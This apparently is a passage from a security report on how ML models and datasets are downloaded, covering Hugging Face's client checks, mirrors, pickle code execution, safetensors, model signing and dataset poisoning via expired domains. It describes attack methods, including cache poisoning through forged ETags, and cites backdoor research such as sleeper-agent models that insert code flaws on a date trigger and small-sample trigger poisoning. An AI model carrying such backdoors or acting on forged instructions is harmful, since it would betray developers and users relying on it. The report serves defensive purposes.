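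The client then puts the file in a cache folder, under a name taken from the ETag, and programs load it from there.

### What the client checks

For an ordinary HTTPS download, the client rejects the file if its size differs from the size in the Hub's description. It does not compute the file's SHA-256 hash, even though it already has the expected value and uses it as the file name.

For Xet, Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to check that the decompressed chunks have the expected length, but doesn't include a hash comparison. A code comment in *xet-client 1.5.2*, a software library for Xet, also describes the length as the value used for validation. A client could do a better check by recomputing the file's hash from its chunks. Denis's *XET* (2026), a draft specification, recommends that programs verify hashes "when possible" but doesn't require it. The component that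 carries out Xet transfers for Hugging Face's client might compare hashes, but the client itself doesn't compare them after the transfer finishes.

A length check catches interrupted downloads but is weak protection against an attacker, because a slightly retrained model saved in the same format usually has exactly the same file size as the original.

A hash comparison would do little to stop an attacker who can impersonate huggingface.co, because the expected hash comes from there too. It would help detect tampering on the servers that store and deliver the large files, because the hash comes from a different server. *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, another client for the Hub, does compare each file's SHA-256 hash with the one in the Hub's records.

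Hugging Face's tool also has a separate command that checks downloaded files against hashes from the Hub and reports any that differ. Few people are likely to run it after every download. If someone suspects interception, running it from another network is safer, because an attacker who could forge the model might also be able to forge the hashes.

### What a fixed commit guarantees

Developers can request a particular commit instead of the main branch. This is a good defence against later changes to the repository, including those made by someone who has stolen the owner's account. It also leaves fewer chances to interfere, because once a file from a fixed commit is cached, the client uses it without contacting the Hub.

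Hugging Face's client puts the commit hash in the web address and relies on the server to return the right files. Unlike Docker, which checks a container image against its digest, the client doesn't check the files against the hash. It also doesn't compare the commit named in the reply with the one it requested, so a server that the client wrongly accepted as genuine could return anything.

If a developer clones the repository with Git and checks out the chosen commit, Git checks the files against the commit by recomputing the hashes that connect them. In place of each large file, the repository stores a small pointer file containing the real file's SHA-256 hash, and Git's extension for large files checks the download against that hash. A developer who got the commit hash from a trustworthy source would therefore notice a substitution. A simpler method is to record the SHA-256 hash of the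 weights in the project's own code and check it before loading them, as uv does for Python packages.

If the client can't reach the Hub but has a cached copy of the model, it uses that copy, and with the default cache it does so without a warning. It treats a failed certificate check as a failed connection, so the developer gets a genuine model but may never learn that someone tried to intercept the download. An attacker could also use this behaviour to keep a team on an old version of the model.

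### Mirrors, company proxies and plain HTTP

One setting replaces huggingface.co with another address. The Hub has been unreachable from mainland China without a VPN since 2023, so many developers there use this setting to download from a public mirror such as hf-mirror.com. HTTPS then proves only that the client has reached the mirror. The mirror's operator controls the files, their hashes and the commit names, so users have to trust the operator as VPN customers trust their VPN company.

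A user may also give the mirror their access token, which works like a password. By default, the client sends the token saved on the computer to whatever address the user has set. If the token has permission to upload, whoever runs the mirror could change the user's own repositories on the Hub, and everyone who downloads from those repositories would receive the changes. A token that can only read public files is safer, and most models can be downloaded without a token.

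The client's download code doesn't require the replacement address to use HTTPS. If a company runs an internal mirror over plain HTTP, an infected laptop in the same office could pose as the router, as Spellbinder does, and both read the tokens and replace the models.

Proxies that inspect employees' web traffic cause the same certificate errors for the Hub as for pip, and the same fix works. Some developers instead clear the setting that lists trusted certificates or replace the client's connection code with a version that ignores certificate errors.

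If certificate checks are off, one bad download can have lasting effects. The hijacking node chooses the ETag and can set it to the genuine file's hash, which anyone can look up on the Hub. The client then stores the attacker's file under the genuine file's name. When the developer later requests the model from a safe network, the client finds a file with the right name and uses it without checking its hash. Hugging Face's verification command should reveal the mismatch, and forcing a new download would replace the file.

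Companies also run models on internal servers and let employees' programs send requests to them, often over plain HTTP. An attacker on the local network could read the prompts and alter the answers without changing the model. If the program is a coding agent, a forged answer could include commands that the agent might run.

### Ollama, ModelScope, PyTorch Hub and direct links

Other download tools differ mainly in whether they compare hashes and where they get them.

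| Channel | Hash check after download | Source of the expected hash |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's client | None by the main client | Not applicable |
| Ollama | SHA-256 of each part | The registry's manifest |
| ModelScope | SHA-256 of each file | ModelScope's own records |
| PyTorch Hub, code | None | Not applicable |
| PyTorch Hub, weights | Optional, off by default | The file's web address |
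| Direct link in a script | None unless the author adds one | The script |

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, downloads them much as Docker downloads images, so it also relies on HTTPS to protect the manifest. It has an option to use registries without HTTPS.

In 2024 the security company Wiz reported that Ollama didn't check whether the hash field in a manifest contained a hash. A malicious registry could put a file path there instead and make Ollama write files elsewhere on the computer, which could let the attacker run code. An attacker on the network path could have used the same flaw against anyone who fetched models from a registry over plain HTTP. Ollama fixed it in version 0.1.34.

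ModelScope is Alibaba's equivalent of the Hugging Face Hub. Its Python client checks a downloaded file's SHA-256 hash against ModelScope's records and deletes the file if they don't match. For a developer in China, downloading a model from its publisher's official ModelScope account is probably safer than using a third-party mirror of Hugging Face, because the publisher's files don't pass through an unknown operator.

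PyTorch Hub can download a project's code from GitHub and run it immediately, so a substituted download would be as dangerous as a fake software update. HTTPS protects the connection to GitHub. For weights, PyTorch has a function that downloads a file from any web address and can check it against part of a SHA-256 hash in the file's name. That hash comes from the developer's own code, so an attacker on the network path can't change it. But the check is off by default and often uses only eight characters of the hash, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker could keep changing a few unimportant bytes in a malicious file until those characters matched, which a modern graphics card could do within minutes.

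Training scripts often contain direct links to weights on a university or company website. Some of these links still begin with "http://", and the script rarely includes a hash to check the file against. Adding a hash check takes one line and protects against interception and later changes on the server.

### What a substituted file could do

The most direct attack uses pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions, including ones that start programs. PyTorch traditionally saves weights this way. A developer who loads a malicious pickle runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, often on a server with GPUs and access to other models.

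PyTorch has reduced this risk. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function by default accepts only the instructions needed to rebuild weights and a few other harmless objects. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but in April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file bypass it in versions up to 2.5.1. Developers who keep an old version for compatibility, or who turn the restriction off because a model won't load, are still exposed.

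Some repositories also include Python code that defines the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, runs this code only if the developer agrees to trust it. Instructions for new models often tell developers to agree. An attacker who could replace files would then need to change only the Python code, whatever format the weights were in.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid these problems. A safetensors file contains a header that describes the arrays of numbers, then the numbers themselves, and nothing to execute. Trail of Bits reviewed the format's code in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

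The programs that read such files can still have security flaws. In January 2026 researchers at Palo Alto Networks described libraries from Apple, NVIDIA and Salesforce that read function names from a model's metadata and called those functions. A malicious model could therefore run code even if its weights were pure data.

Transformers has traditionally looked for a safetensors file first and, if the repository doesn't have one, for a pickle. An attacker on the path could also avoid safetensors by replying that the file doesn't exist and serving a pickle instead. Developers can prevent this by setting the library to accept only safetensors.

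Even if the target loads only data, the attacker can still change how the model behaves. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open language model, to give a false answer about who first walked on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

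Neither experiment involved intercepting a download. An interceptor could prepare an altered model in advance, but would have to know which model the target would use and hope that the target built a product on it. An espionage group that wants documents and passwords would probably prefer a pickle or a Python file, which gives access at once and can install the group's existing backdoors. Altered weights make more sense if the aim is to influence the target's own products, for example by making a coding assistant write code with a flaw that the attackers know about.

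### How common unsafe files are

Andreas Kellas and colleagues, in their 2025 work on PickleBall, a tool for loading pickles more safely, found that 44.9 percent of popular models on the Hub still used the pickle format. Of those models, 15 percent did not work under restrictive loading rules, which gives people who need them a reason to turn the protection off. The 44.9 percent figure measures what publishers had uploaded. The share of users who load pickles may be lower, because a repository can contain both pickle and safetensors files and the library defaults to safetensors.

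Counts of dangerous files depend heavily on how they are detected. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, and its automated scanner had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of these may not be attacks, since a scanner can flag a function that the model's author used for a legitimate reason.

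In a 2024 study, Jian Zhao and colleagues spent three months scanning a copy of the Hub at the Chinese company Ant Group for malicious code. Among about 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, their detection system found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Malicious uploads that the system could detect were therefore rare.

The PickleBall figures are more relevant to interception than the number of malicious uploads, because an attacker can replace a file after the Hub has scanned it. The attack works only if the victim's software will run what it receives, and users of about 7 percent of popular models (15 percent of the 44.9 percent) have a reason to turn off the protection against this. Ant Group's arrangement suggests a defence, because a company that keeps its own copy of the models it uses can scan the files after they have crossed the internet.

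### Model signing

A publisher's signature would let users check that a model hasn't been altered, however it reached them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, after work by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. When a user verifies the model, the tool recomputes the hashes, and verification fails if anyone has altered or removed a file.

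Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the publisher's identity, such as an email account or an automated build process, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no long-term key for an intruder to steal.

The user still has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name. As with software updates, a valid signature doesn't show that the file is the latest version or that nobody tampered with it before the publisher signed it.

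NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. Signing still has little benefit for most other models in 2026, because Hugging Face's client doesn't verify publishers' signatures. PyPI's attestations have the same limitation. A company can get more out of signing by checking each outside model once, signing it with its own key, and configuring its training and production servers to reject models without that signature. This would also protect models downloaded from an internal server that still uses plain HTTP.

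### Datasets fetched from web links

The Hub delivers datasets the same way as models, with the same checks. Datasets could once include Python scripts that ran when someone loaded the data, but Hugging Face's datasets library dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0 in 2025. A substituted dataset is now more likely to corrupt what a model learns than to run code.

Some of the largest image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Even if the list arrives intact, the pictures come from many servers that the dataset's makers don't control.

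Anyone can buy an expired domain name and put new pictures at its old addresses. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that, in 2022, an attacker could have spent 60 dollars on such domains and taken control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same percentage of a similar dataset called COYO-700M.

Altering a small number of training examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In earlier experiments on a set of three million captioned images, Carlini and Andreas Terzis needed to alter only three to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. With 300, they could make it misclassify any picture that had a small patch added to it. For text, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could teach language models of very different sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger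 phrase. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study doesn't establish that so few documents would be enough for a more useful attack.

An attacker inside the internet provider of a company downloading such a dataset could replace any picture sent over plain HTTP, whichever website it came from, without buying domains. HTTPS links would be safe from this attacker, but not from someone who had bought the domain, since the new owner can get a genuine certificate. Buying domains also affects everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, while interception affects one company and leaves the original websites unchanged.

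Hashes in the list would protect against both attackers if the dataset's makers computed them from the pictures they originally saw. Carlini and colleagues found that few of the large datasets included any. img2dataset, a common tool for downloading these collections, can compare hashes if the list contains them and the user turns the check on. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, so a strict check also discards many harmless copies.

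A company can accept that loss, or it can use a dataset whose maker distributes the pictures themselves along with their hashes. If neither is practical, it can skip the plain HTTP links, which stops an interceptor from replacing pictures but doesn't protect against expired domains. Downloading the collection once and keeping a hashed copy protects every later training run, but any picture an attacker replaced during the download stays in the copy.
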